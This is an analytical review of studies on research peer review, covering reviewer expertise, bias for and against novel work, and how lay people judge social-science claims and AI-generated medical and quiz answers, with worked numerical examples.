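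The grades may understate how much expertise matters, because graders were asked to look for clear, specific and constructive feedback, and a comment can be all of these and still be wrong. For example, an astronomer might write that a galaxy is too faint to detect in the four hours requested and suggest asking for ten. This sounds helpful, but if she used the sensitivity of an older instrument, four hours may be plenty, and a grader would notice only by repeating the calculation. A serious error was supposed to earn a low grade, but many graders knew no more about the subject than the reviewer they were grading. The comments also don't show whether reviewers put the ten proposals in the right order, which is what decides who gets the telescope. Carpenter and Corvillón themselves say that the grades are subjective.

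Applicants were less impressed by outsiders. In a 2021 ALMA survey, they were more likely to call a comment inaccurate or unhelpful than helpful if the reviewer had claimed little or no knowledge of the topic. Applicants know their own proposals well, so they may catch mistakes that other graders miss. But they could also see the rank given with each comment, and they tended to dislike comments with bad ranks, which outsiders gave more often.

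The European Southern Observatory (ESO) ran a similar test that partly avoids this problem. *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning* (Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues, 2020) describes an exercise in which 167 astronomers reviewed each other's proposals without affecting who got observing time. Applicants saw all their comments and which quarter of the overall ranking their proposal fell in, but not how each reviewer had ranked it. They still rarely found non-experts' comments very helpful, and rarely found experts' comments unhelpful. The tone of a comment may have given away its author's opinion, and only 136 people answered. Even so, outsiders' comments are probably worse in ways that the applicant can see but another reviewer can't.

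### Do reviewers know what they don't know?

If reviewers could tell when a proposal was outside their expertise, funders could ask them to say so and give those scores less weight. At ESO, Kerzendorf and colleagues compared reviewers' own ratings of their knowledge with estimates based on their papers. The two were opposite, one indicating expert and the other no knowledge, in only about 10% of cases. When the papers suggested no knowledge, the reviewers agreed about 80% of the time.

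Neither of these directly measures what someone knows. *Traditional statistical representations outperform generative AI in identifying expert peer reviewers* (Amado Olivo, Jerabkova and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of measuring expertise, using 435 ESO proposals and 379 reviewers. Each team had put forward a reviewer, and the test was how high each method ranked that person among the people best suited to judge the team's own proposal. The best method, which counts words and gives more weight to rare ones, ranked this person in the top 25 for 79.5% of the proposals. GPT-4o mini, an old and small language model, did so for 51.5%.

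For one proposal in five, even the best of these methods missed somebody who had helped to write it. Such errors in measuring distance usually make its effect look smaller than it is. This may also apply to the Novo Nordisk and endocrine studies, since both inferred expertise from publications. The word-counting method also matched what reviewers said about their own expertise better than the keywords they had picked from ESO's list did. Keywords were also unreliable at ALMA, where in 1,370 cases a reviewer reported little or no knowledge of a proposal's subject even though it matched the keywords she had chosen. Students accounted for a disproportionate share of these cases. The keywords may have been too broad, or people may only find out how little they know about a subject when they have to judge work on it.

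Reviewers seem to have a fair idea of which subjects they know, but that doesn't mean they know when their judgement is wrong. The experts at the Novo Nordisk Foundation worked on the subjects they were judging and would presumably have said so, yet their most enthusiastic scores were the least accurate. Similarly, higher confidence was associated with lower accuracy among the forecasters that DellaVigna and Vivalt studied. A funder can use reviewers' own reports of their expertise to decide who should read a proposal, but has much less reason to use them to decide whose score to believe.

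### Why experts look harsher in some records and kinder in others

The endocrine experiment found that reviewers closer to the topic gave lower scores. At the Novo Nordisk Foundation, however, experts gave slightly better scores than non-experts, by about a sixth of a step on a five-step scale, and Li found favouritism towards close applicants. Gallo, Sullivan and Glisson (2016), in *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, analysed 1,450 evaluations of 725 biomedical applications from ordinary funding decisions. Reviewers who rated their own expertise more highly also tended to give harsher scores, although the seniority of the reviewer and the applicant seemed to affect the pattern.

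| Study | Did reviewers know who had applied? | What they produced | Closer reviewers were |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boudreau and colleagues | No | Scores, with no meeting | Harsher |
| Gallo and colleagues | Yes | Scores | Harsher |
| Li | Yes | A panel's decision | Kinder |
| Franzoni and colleagues | Yes | Scores before a meeting | Kinder |
| Donovan Meyer and colleagues | No | Ranks, with no meeting | Kinder than those with little knowledge, harsher than those with some |

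Blinding may explain part of this pattern, but it can't explain all of it. Reviewers who can see names may be more lenient toward colleagues, who mostly work on similar things. This fits the endocrine experiment, where reviewers could not see names, and the two sets of records in which reviewers could see names and experts were kinder. But Gallo and colleagues' reviewers also knew who the applicants were, and the experts among them were harsher. ALMA hides names, and its harshest reviewers were those who claimed the least knowledge.

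Someone who sits on a committee for years may also come to see herself as the representative of her subject and argue for its share of the money. The reviewers in the endocrine experiment had no committee and no future rounds. The Novo Nordisk members scored proposals before any discussion, so they had not yet had a chance to persuade one another. But they knew that staff would set aside the proposals with the worst scores, and that these would be discussed only if a member asked. A member who wanted money for her subject therefore had a good reason to score its proposals generously. Advocacy is a plausible explanation for the generous scoring in both Li's data and Franzoni and colleagues', and a funder could test it by having some members score proposals that they knew their committee would never discuss.

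The difference between scoring and ranking probably explains less. A reviewer who can't follow a proposal can give it a polite 7 without affecting any other proposal. If she has to rank it, placing it high out of politeness pushes down a proposal that she understands and likes, so she may put the confusing one near the bottom. That could be why ALMA's least knowledgeable reviewers were harsh. Ranking can't explain the Novo Nordisk result, because those reviewers gave scores.

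Selective assignment is harder to rule out. Proposals in the committee's main subjects may be better, perhaps because stronger applicants choose calls that suit them. Staff send these proposals to the experts, so the experts' average score would be higher even if experts and non-experts would give any proposal the same score. The Novo Nordisk averages compare scores for different proposals, and the gap is small enough that selective assignment could explain all of it. Li's comparison of permanent and temporary members is much less vulnerable to this problem, and the endocrine experiment is even less so because it randomly assigned what each reviewer read.

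Reviewers' generosity may not rise or fall steadily with their knowledge. At ALMA, reviewers with some knowledge of a field were the most generous, perhaps because they knew enough to see why a proposal was exciting but too little to see what was wrong with it. People in the field could see both, while people who knew nothing about it may have seen neither and marked the proposal down for being hard to follow. The endocrine experiment may have found a steady trend because all its reviewers were accomplished medical researchers, few of whom would have been completely lost. This is a guess, and the ALMA data are weaker because reviewers rated their knowledge afterwards. It would be easy to ask them before they rank anything.

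Expertise probably lowers scores because specialists notice more flaws, but also raises them because specialists care more about their subject. The balance depends on what the institution rewards. The randomised result is the strongest evidence of how specialists judge when they have little to gain, but it is a poor guide to how they will behave on a standing committee. If a funder's own experts already score too generously, taking a point off every distant reviewer's score because of the endocrine experiment might make its decisions worse.

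In both studies that could compare judgements with later citations, people close to the subject were better at telling stronger work from weaker. These findings on accuracy are more consistent than the five studies' findings on direction. Franzoni and colleagues warn that this accuracy is not a reason to fill a committee with experts on the same subject, because averaging would not remove their shared enthusiasm, which might get worse. They suggest bringing in outside specialists for proposals that no committee member knows enough about, and studying what happens when a funder pools reviewers whose biases differ.

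## How highly novel work has fared with reviewers

Knowing a subject well may help a reviewer less when a proposal departs from all earlier work on it. Scientists make opposite complaints about how reviewers treat such work. *Is novel research worth doing?* (Teplitskiy, Peng and colleagues, 2022) quotes the chief medical officer of the American Cancer Society as saying that "no one wants to fund wild new ideas." *How should novelty be valued in science?*, an essay in the journal *eLife*, objects that funders and journals increasingly value novelty, while research that merely adds to earlier findings ends up in lesser journals. Testing either complaint requires measuring novelty in thousands of papers.

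### Measuring novelty from references

Most large studies look for novelty in a paper's reference list. If a paper combines two bodies of work that nobody has combined before, it will probably cite journals that no earlier paper has cited together. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2017), in *Bias against Novelty in Science*, list the journals that a paper cites, form every possible pair, and pick out the pairs that are new since 1980. A new pair counts for more if the two journals are unlike each other:

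novelty = sum, over all new pairs, of (1 − similarity of the two journals)

Similarity is again a cosine, calculated this time from the company each journal keeps. Suppose no paper has ever cited journals A and B together. Over the past three years, papers have cited A alongside three other journals 3, 0 and 5 times, and B alongside the same three journals 6, 2 and 3 times. The similarity of A and B is

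(3×6 + 0×2 + 5×3) ÷ (√34 × √49) = 33 ÷ 40.8 = 0.81

so this pair adds only 0.19 to the paper's score. A new pair with a similarity of 0.1 would add 0.9, and a paper with both pairs would score 1.09.

A 2001 paper on valproic acid, a drug for epilepsy and bipolar disorder, had one of the highest scores in its field. Its authors discovered that the drug blocks an enzyme that helps switch genes off, which suggested it could also be used against cancer. The paper cites 42 journals, which make 861 pairs. Nine of these were new, including *Gene Expression* with the *Journal of Clinical Psychiatry*, giving a total score of 6.89. Only 11% of the articles that Wang and colleagues examined had any new pair, and most of those had just one. They call a paper highly novel if it scores in the top 1% of its field.

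An older measure, from Uzzi and colleagues (2013), also gives credit for pairs that are unusual but not new. It compares how often papers cite two journals together with how often they would if someone shuffled the references at random:

z = (observed number − expected number) ÷ standard deviation of the shuffled numbers

If papers cite a pair 4 times in a year, and shuffling produces that pair 10 times on average with a standard deviation of 3, the pair's z-score is −2. A paper's novelty depends on its most unusual pairs (the tenth with the lowest z-scores), while its conventionality depends on its median pair, so one paper can score high on both.

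Neither measure can detect a surprising result that comes from familiar sources. *A Review on the Novelty Measurements of Academic Papers* (Zhao and Zhang, 2025) describes a comparison in which Uzzi's scores agreed with experts' assessments of novelty and Wang's did not. Wang and colleagues' measure also relies partly on hindsight. To screen out accidental pairings, it counts a new pair only if another paper uses it within three years, so a combination ignored for those three years scores nothing. Wang and colleagues report that their main results hold without this rule.

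### Slow recognition, mostly from other fields

Wang and colleagues applied their measure to 661,643 articles from 2001 and followed the citations for 15 years. Compared with papers that had no new pairs, highly novel papers had 18% higher odds of reaching the most-cited tenth of their field, but also 15% higher odds of landing in the least-cited tenth. Their odds of reaching the top 1% were 57% higher, which would raise a chance of 0.9% to only about 1.4%. These figures are adjusted for field, number of references and number of authors.

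Highly novel papers also took longer to become highly cited. Based on their first two years of citations, they were less likely than other papers to be in the top 1%, and they moved ahead only from the fourth year. They had appeared in journals with impact factors (the average number of citations to a journal's recent articles) about 17% lower than those of comparable papers. Lower-impact journals can't fully explain the delay, because novel papers in high-impact journals had the same delay.

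Most of the eventual recognition came from other fields. A highly novel paper had 95% higher odds of being in the top 1% for citations from other fields than a paper with no new pairs. For citations from its own field, it was at a disadvantage for about the first six years and showed no detectable advantage even after 15.

Wang and colleagues conclude from this that a panel from a single discipline may miss part of a novel paper's value. The evidence doesn't support the stronger claim that distant judges are better at recognising novel work. A paper that combines psychiatry with gene regulation is useful to both groups, so it's unsurprising that it finds readers in both. Those readers also selected themselves. A cancer researcher who cites the valproic acid paper has found a use for it, but the thousands of outsiders who saw nothing in it don't appear among its citations. A kidney specialist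 whom an editor picks to review a novel thyroid paper is more like a random member of that uncounted group. A funder could act on Wang and colleagues' conclusion by inviting a reviewer from the field most likely to use the result, who may not be the nearest expert or a randomly chosen outsider.

These findings also come from published papers, so they are weak evidence of what reviewers did. Journals with high impact factors may have rejected the novel papers, or their authors may never have submitted them there. Information Matters' *Higher Novelty, Longer Handling Process* (2022) describes a study by Liang, Mao and Li of about 700,000 publications, in which more novel papers spent longer in the editorial process. The extra time could be due to hostile reviewers or to editors having trouble finding qualified ones.

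### Submissions to 49 journals

Teplitskiy and colleagues used Uzzi's measure to analyse about 27,000 manuscripts, both accepted and rejected, submitted to *Cell*, *Cell Reports* and 47 physics journals. The journals accepted 32% of them. After adjustment for differences such as the number of authors and references, the acceptance rate was 5.9 percentage points higher for the most novel fifth than for the least novel fifth. Conventionality helped even more, with a gap of 19.9 points, so manuscripts that placed an unusual combination within a familiar literature did best.

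Editors were responsible for most of the preference for novelty. They were more likely to send novel manuscripts out for review. Reviewers were roughly neutral, except at the physics journals, where they slightly favoured novel work. Editors' final acceptance rate was 7 points higher for the most novel fifth of manuscripts than for the least novel fifth, even when reviewers had liked the manuscripts equally. At *Cell* this gap was 18 points.

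The study's main weakness is that it leaves out many rejected manuscripts. Teplitskiy and colleagues calculated novelty from published reference lists, so they could include a rejected manuscript only if it later appeared elsewhere and they could find it. They could not trace 46% of the manuscripts *Cell* rejected, compared with 5% of those it accepted. For the physics journals, the analysis covers 6,785 of 44,350 submissions.

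Suppose a journal gets 100 novel and 100 ordinary manuscripts and accepts 30 of each. If researchers can trace 50 of the ordinary rejects but only 40 of the novel ones, the acceptance rates will seem to be

ordinary: 30 ÷ (30 + 50) = 37.5%
novel: 30 ÷ (30 + 40) = 42.9%

The journal has no preference, yet novel work appears to have an advantage of 5.4 points, almost as large as the one in the study. Nobody knows whether rejected novel papers are harder to trace, though very strange papers plausibly have more trouble finding another journal. Teplitskiy and colleagues checked their result on manuscripts for which they had the original submission, and novelty still predicted acceptance. But that check seems to cover only manuscripts that also had a published version. If so, it addresses changes during revision but not the missing papers.

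The study is good evidence against a large, general penalty for novelty at these journals. It is weaker evidence that they favour novelty.

### Why grants and journals might differ

Boudreau and colleagues found that reviewers penalized the most novel grant proposals, while Teplitskiy and colleagues found no penalty for novel manuscripts. Both could be right, because a manuscript comes with results. Teplitskiy and colleagues take this explanation from a model by Gross and Bergstrom, in which scientists value findings that change their minds. A finding can change a reviewer's mind only if she doubted it beforehand, and a grant applicant has to face that doubt without data.

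For example, a reviewer might give a routine claim a 60% chance of being true and a radical one 10%. At the proposal stage, the routine claim looks far better. Suppose both projects go ahead, and each produces results that are 20 times as likely if its claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes's rule, the probability of the routine claim rises from 60% to 97%, and that of the radical claim from 10% to 69%. The radical claim is still less certain, but its probability has risen by 59 points, compared with only 37 for the routine claim. An unbiased reviewer who wants to learn as much as possible could therefore turn down the radical proposal and later welcome the radical paper.

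The measures differ too. Boudreau and colleagues counted only entirely new combinations, while a manuscript could reach Teplitskiy's top fifth with journal pairs that were merely uncommon. Judging by Wang's figures, about nine papers in ten contain no new pair, so many manuscripts in that top fifth may not have been very radical. A penalty that applied only to the most extreme 1% would hardly show up in such a large group.

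Another of Teplitskiy and colleagues' results hints at a penalty of this kind. Editors and reviewers disliked manuscripts that cited an unusually wide range of journals for the length of their reference lists, and acceptance fell by 4.6 points for each standard deviation of extra breadth. Teplitskiy's comparison of novel and less novel manuscripts holds breadth constant. But 96% of the new pairs in Wang's data joined journals from different disciplines, so some of what Wang counts as novelty may count as breadth in Teplitskiy's study.

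### Disagreement and bad news

Novel work could also suffer from the way reviewers influence one another. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, tested this influence in two real grant competitions with 369 evaluators and 97 projects. After scoring a proposal, evaluators saw other reviewers' scores, which the researchers had arranged to be higher or lower than their own, and could then revise their score. Lower scores had more influence than higher ones. Evaluators who saw lower scores looked for weaknesses, while those who saw similar or higher scores wrote shorter comments, often about how confident they were in their own judgement.

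This asymmetry hurts proposals that divide reviewers. Suppose two reviewers give a proposal 8 and 4, and then see each other's scores. If the 8 drops to 6.5 and the 4 rises only to 4.5, the average falls from 6 to 5.5. A proposal that got 6 from both stays at 6. The experiment varied the scores, not the novelty of the projects, so it shows a bias against novel work only if such work divides reviewers more than other work does.

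For work outside science, the University of Utah's *The fate of novel ideas* describes five studies by Johnson and Proudfoot, which drew on 523 evaluations of films at the Sundance festival and on business ideas from the television programme *Shark Tank*. People disagreed more about the value of the more novel films and ventures. They also took mixed reviews as a bad sign and withdrew their support, although some disagreement is normal when an idea is new. Johnson's explanation is that people share few reference points for something unfamiliar, so each falls back on personal knowledge and taste.

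Scientific reviewers don't seem to follow this pattern. Neither the endocrine experiment nor the records of *Cell* and the physics journals showed more disagreement about novel work. The journal records reduce each review to a yes or a no, which could hide differences in enthusiasm, but the endocrine reviewers used a ten-point scale. Scientists may not dislike disagreement either. In *Choose Your Moments* (Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader, 2023), biomedical researchers chose between hypothetical projects with different sets of review scores and preferred those that had divided the reviewers. The researchers closest to the subject had the strongest preference. If they chose the same way on a real panel, a divisive proposal's strongest support might come from domain experts.

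### Stated risks and stated strengths

A novel proposal usually has obvious risks and distant benefits. Gallo and Schmaling (2022), in *Peer review: Risk and risk tolerance*, examined how reviewers weigh the two. They asked 605 experienced grant reviewers to imagine sitting on an NIH panel and hearing a colleague summarise an application that they had not read themselves. Each reviewer scored one summary with no weaknesses and another in which the applicant was inexperienced, the research plan was risky, or both. All the summaries described the innovation in the same way.

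Most reviewers gave the riskier application a worse score: 65% when the risk lay in the applicant, 79% when it lay in the plan and 88% when it lay in both. Their scores also varied more as the risks increased. Reviewers still rated the innovation about the same, but their opinion of it had less influence on their overall score. Gallo and Schmaling conclude that risks dominate strengths in the evaluation of proposals.

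That is slightly stronger than the experiment supports, because only the risks varied. Reviewers never compared a modest benefit with an enormous one. The risks were also described much more specifically than the benefits. In one summary, the risk was that toxicity in the first stage would prevent the researchers from completing the rest, whereas the benefit was just a "high potential for translational impact." Gallo and Schmaling acknowledge this difference and suggest it may explain part of the result. If so, applicants with novel ideas might do better by describing exactly what success would make possible. The risks also did not result from novelty, since a routine project can have an inexperienced leader too.

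Reviewers whose research was close to the application scored it no differently from the rest. This is weak evidence about the effect of a reviewer's distance from the field, because everyone relied on the same 300–400-word summary. A thyroid specialist, for example, can't use her knowledge of a laboratory test if the summary doesn't mention it.

### Do authors and reviewers see the same contribution?

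A reviewer might also undervalue a paper because she sees a different contribution in it than its authors do. Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Examining the Cognitive Gap Between Authors and Peer Reviewers*, compared how authors and reviewers described the contributions of 15,328 papers in *Nature Communications*, which publishes many of its reviews. They used language models to find sentences in which authors promoted a new theory, method or result, and sentences in which reviewers commented on novelty.

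Authors mostly promoted their results, which 87% of papers presented as new. Reviewers also commented on results more than on anything else, but of their comments on novelty that fell into one of the three categories, half were about methods or theory. (The first figure is a share of papers and the second a share of sentences, so they aren't directly comparable.) When authors claimed a new result, at least one reviewer praised the novelty of the results 49% of the time. In most of the other cases the reviewers probably didn't disagree, and may have praised the paper in general terms or not mentioned novelty at all. Explicit criticism was very rare, as one would expect, since the journal had accepted these papers.

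The overlap may also exaggerate how well reviewers understood the original manuscript. Yang and Zhang took the authors' claims from the published introductions, which authors can rewrite after reading the reviews. If a reviewer points out that the method is the most original part of a paper, the authors may add that claim to the introduction.

Yang and Zhang also found that stronger promotional language was associated with more favourable comments on novelty, but only in the third of papers with the most unusual references. This could mean that researchers need to explain what is new about very novel work. But the effect is tiny, and the statistical model explains only about 1% of the variation in reviewers' comments. Yang and Zhang also conclude that promotion backfires for less novel papers, but their results show no significant effect for those papers.

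### Rejected papers that became famous

The best-known evidence that reviewers dislike novelty comes from famous mistakes. *Nature* rejected Enrico Fermi's paper on the weak interaction, one of the fundamental forces of physics, as "too removed from reality." Walker and Rocha da Silva (2015), in *Emerging trends in peer review*, cite research by Campanario showing that reviewers initially rejected many papers that later earned their authors Nobel prizes. Gregor Mendel's work on heredity, often cited as another example, is a different case. It was available, but other scientists took 34 years to recognize its importance, which is the kind of delay that Wang and colleagues measured.

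These cases show that expert reviewers can reject outstanding work. They can't show how often this happens, or whether the reviewers were bad at their job. Suppose reviewers read 1,000 extremely novel papers, 10 of which are breakthroughs, and reject 900, including 5 of the breakthroughs.

| | Rejected | Accepted | Rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakthroughs | 5 | 5 | 50% |
| Other papers | 895 | 95 | 90% |

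These reviewers were five times as likely to accept a breakthrough as another paper, so they could tell good work from bad to a useful degree. But people will remember only the 5 breakthroughs they rejected, because nobody writes about the 895 strange papers that deserved rejection, and few write about the reviewers who accepted the other 5 breakthroughs.

Famous cases can also make reviewers look better than they are. Fermi's rejection became a story because the work survived it. According to research that Teplitskiy and colleagues cite, scientists abandon a third to a half of the projects they fail to get funded. If one of those would have led to a breakthrough, there is no paper to show that turning it down was a mistake. Collecting more stories can't correct either problem. A fair count would have to start with all the novel work that reviewers saw, before anybody knew how it would turn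 out.

### A mistake or a fair discount?

The endocrine experiment left open whether its penalty for novelty was a fair allowance for risk. To see what the answer depends on, suppose a routine project has an 80% chance of producing something worth 7 points, and a radical project has a 10% chance of producing something worth 60. Their expected values are

routine: 0.8 × 7 = 5.6
radical: 0.1 × 60 = 6

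Reviewers will choose the routine project if they judge by the chance of success, and the radical one if they judge by expected value. But if the radical project's chance of success is 5% rather than 10%, its expected value is only 3 and the low score is right. The decision depends on telling these two chances apart, and there is little reason to think anyone can do this reliably for a new idea.

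A reviewer might also mark the radical project down simply because it is uncertain. That is harder to defend in a large funder, which can spread its risk. If it supported 100 independent projects, each with a 10% chance of success, the probability that all of them would fail is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.003%. A programme manager with three projects and a career to protect can't spread the risk nearly as widely.

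In Wang and colleagues' data, highly novel papers received about 16% more citations than comparable papers over 15 years, so there is no sign that they were worth less on average. But these were all accepted papers. If reviewers had held novel work to a higher standard, the accepted novel papers would be unusually good and would do well even if most novel ideas were poor. For proposals, there are no results from the novel projects that evaluators turn down, because nobody runs the experiments, according to a project summary from the Innovation Growth Lab.

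In *Bias in Grant Peer Review*, Bento (2025) registered an experiment to test whether reviewers penalise risk. For each of 133 proposals, three reviewers use the funder's normal form. A fourth first lists the project's possible outcomes, rates the value of each from 0 to 10 and estimates its probability. Multiplying each value by its probability and adding the results gives an expected value, which the researchers can compare with the ordinary scores. If risky proposals rank lower on the ordinary form than on expected value, reviewers are probably penalising risk as such. But the fourth reviewer is always the last to join, and late joiners may differ from early ones. The method also can't show whether the estimated probabilities are accurate.

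To find out whether reviewers misjudge novel work, a funder would have to support some proposals that its reviewers had scored badly, chosen by lottery, and compare novel and routine projects that had received the same score. Reviewers would have been too hard on novelty if the novel projects turned out better, and too kind if they turned out worse. The funder would need to wait well beyond the usual two or three years and count recognition from other fields. With a standard design, detecting a rise from 0.9% to 1.4% in the chance of a top-1% result takes about 7,000 projects in each group, more than all the proposals in the Novo Nordisk Foundation's records. Several funders would have to pool their results, or measure a more common kind of success and risk missing the rare breakthroughs they most want to find.

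## Experiments with lay people judging science and AI answers

Most of the outsiders in the studies of funding and publication were researchers. Lay judges have much less background to draw on. Testing their judgment requires claims that are simple enough to explain and that somebody has already checked. Social science has such claims because large projects have repeated many of its best-known studies.

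Hoogeveen, Sarafoglou and Wagenmakers (2020), in *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, asked 233 people without a doctorate in psychology to predict the results of 27 replications, 14 of which had succeeded. Participants read a short, plain-language description of each original study's hypothesis, method and main finding. One study, for example, had found that people reported lower well-being after comparing themselves with somebody respected and well liked.

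Participants who saw only the descriptions were right 59% of the time, modestly better than the 52% they would have scored by saying yes to every study. Accuracy rose to 67% in a second condition, where the description came with a statement of how strong the original evidence was. The Association for Psychological Science's *It Doesn’t Take a Scientist To See Through Implausible Research* reports that the statement gave a Bayes factor and described it in words, such as "moderate evidence." A Bayes factor is how many times more probable the data are if the effect exists than if it doesn't. An expert's endorsement multiplies the odds by the same kind of ratio. Participants leaned towards saying yes, but a separate analysis showed that their success came from telling the studies apart rather than from this lean.

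The group did much better when it agreed. *Preprint*, a summary by Hoogeveen and colleagues on the blog Bayesian Spectacles, ranks the studies by participants' average confidence that they would replicate. Nine of the ten studies that people most expected to replicate did so (the exception was the one about well-being), and none of the four they most doubted did. People were divided on the other 13, five of which replicated. Fourteen clear verdicts is a small sample, and the ranking combines both conditions, but a funder or editor could give lay judges more weight when nearly all of them agree.

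Participants had an easier job than a reviewer because researchers had already extracted each paper's central claim and put it in plain words, and the claims were about human behaviour, which everyone has some experience of. Participants mostly needed to judge whether a claim was plausible. This worked because surprising findings replicated less often, but a judge who relies on plausibility will also reject surprising findings that are true. Judging by plausibility also gives little protection against false claims that sound ordinary, and AI systems can produce many of those.

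### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024, later published in *NEJM AI*), Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues tested whether lay people notice when medical answers are wrong. They took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on a health website and had GPT-3, an early language model, answer them too. Four physicians rated the AI's answers, of which 56% counted as highly accurate and 44% as less accurate. The team then drew 30 answers of each kind and 30 from the website's doctors, and ran three experiments with 100 people each.

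In the first experiment, participants guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right 50–53% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. Their confidence averaged nearly 4 out of 5, whether they were right or wrong.

In the second, participants rated the answers without knowing where they came from:

| | Doctors' answers | Accurate AI answers | Less accurate AI answers |
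|---|---|---|---|
| Judged valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthiness (1 to 5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Would follow the advice (1 to 5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |

People were about as willing to follow the advice in the less accurate AI answers as in the accurate ones or a doctor's, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

Shekar and colleagues stress that people trusted inaccurate AI answers as much as doctors' answers. This is less alarming than it sounds, because the doctors' answers were themselves imperfect. Six other physicians, who didn't know the sources, found no significant difference in accuracy between the doctors' answers and the AI's answers overall. Hedrih (2025), in *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice*, points out that doctors answer on the website voluntarily and may not give their best. Some of their answers were also hurried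 and full of typing errors, and participants found them harder to understand.

A better test of the participants is whether they could tell the AI's accurate answers from its less accurate ones. They called 95% of the first kind valid and 87% of the second. By Bayes's rule, a verdict of "valid" multiplies the odds that an answer is accurate by

0.95 ÷ 0.87 = 1.09

Among all the AI's answers, 56% were accurate. Among those that a participant approved, the share would be about 58%, so approval tells us almost nothing. A verdict of "not valid" is more informative and would lower the share to about 33%, but participants seldom gave one. (The less accurate group also included answers that three physicians had marked "maybe" and one had marked "yes", so some of the approval was probably reasonable.)

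The participants were also imagining themselves as the patient, and people who are actually ill might be more careful. Other studies of whether people follow health chatbots' advice rely mostly on what people say they would do, too, according to *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a review of research on these chatbots.

Experts seem to see differences that lay people miss. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), five physicians and ten lay people rated answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude to questions of the kind patients ask. The physicians rated the three systems clearly differently, while the lay people rated them about equally well. This is only weak evidence because the study had so few raters.

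### Models alone and people using them

In Shekar's study, participants read finished answers to other people's questions. Real users also have to describe the problem, and the results depend on how well they do so. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial in *Nature Medicine*, followed 1,298 people in Britain through the whole process.

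Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on how urgently each patient needed care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants played the patient, chose a level of care and named the conditions they had considered. Some could consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge.

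When Bean and colleagues gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming one that people using the models had, which would raise a 34% chance to about 48%. The models alone chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time, while participants did so about 43% of the time with or without a model.

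In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition at some point in 66–73% of conversations, depending on the model. Out of 100 cases, the models could have named a relevant condition in about 95 and did so in about 69, while users reported one in about 34. So roughly 26 cases went wrong before the user had a correct suggestion to judge, and roughly 35 went wrong afterwards.

Missing information explains much of the first loss. Bean and colleagues examined 30 conversations and found that the user's first message left out important details in 16 of them. The user mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described symptoms of a bleed around the brain in nearly the same words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

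The second loss looks more like poor judgement, though a user might also have skimmed the reply or listed only one of several conditions. How well people chose among the suggestions is a better measure of judgement. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct, which is about how often a random choice among them would be right. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so their judgement added little.

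A few users found ways to test the model. One held back some information on purpose and later used it to check the model's suggestions, a sensible method for someone who can't judge the medicine directly. Others relied on weaker signs. One user explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident."

All three models are now old, as Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024. A newer model might prompt users for the missing symptoms, which would reduce the first kind of failure. It might also reduce the second by giving one correct suggestion, which would leave the user little to judge. Bean and colleagues think it unclear whether better models will lead to better results for users, and nobody appears to have repeated the trial with the models of 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, from the American Academy of Family Physicians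 (AAFP), describes a more recent test by Ramaswamy and colleagues of ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The system had significant limitations in deciding how urgently acute patients needed care. But Ramaswamy and colleagues gave 60 written cases directly to the system, so their test did not measure how well lay people judge its answers.

### Length, fluency and stated confidence

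If lay judges can't assess the content of an answer, they have to use indirect signs. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, measured how well some of these signs work. They showed 301 people a model's answers to exam or trivia questions, each with an explanation, and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. The models, all now old, were GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and a small version of GPT-4o.

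Steyvers and colleagues used one measure for whether people trusted the models too much or too little, and another for whether they trusted the right answers more than the wrong ones. The first measure groups answers by how confident the person was and compares this with how many answers were correct:

calibration error = sum, over all groups, of (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

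Suppose someone is 90% confident in each of 60 answers, of which 60% are correct, and 50% confident in each of another 40, of which 45% are correct. The error is 0.6 × 30 + 0.4 × 5 = 20 percentage points. Like lean, this error can be large even when someone ranks the answers well.

The second measure is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. If a person is 90% and 70% confident in two correct answers, and 80% and 60% confident in two wrong ones, the correct answer gets more confidence in three of the four possible pairings of a correct answer with a wrong one, so the score is 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect discrimination would give 1.

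Participants who read the models' ordinary explanations scored only 0.59–0.60 and, on the exam questions, overestimated how often the models were right. The models scored 0.75–0.78, based on the probability they assigned to their own answers, which users don't normally see. Steyvers and colleagues chose questions covering the whole range of this probability, which probably raised the models' scores. Still, the probabilities contained information about the models' reliability that was missing from their explanations.

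Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better judges. For GPT-3.5, the median length was 115 words for long explanations, 34 for short ones, and about 9 for the shortest version, which gave only the answer and the model's confidence. Across the models, participants scored 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the shortest version, which was not a reliable difference.

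Stated confidence had a strong effect too. People trusted an answer most when it began with "I am sure," less with "I am somewhat sure," and least with "I am not sure." When Steyvers and colleagues selected only the ratings in which the wording happened to match the model's actual confidence, people were less overconfident in the model's answers and better at telling right ones from wrong ones. Their own answers to the exam questions did not become more accurate, however, since a warning that an answer is doubtful doesn't reveal the right one.

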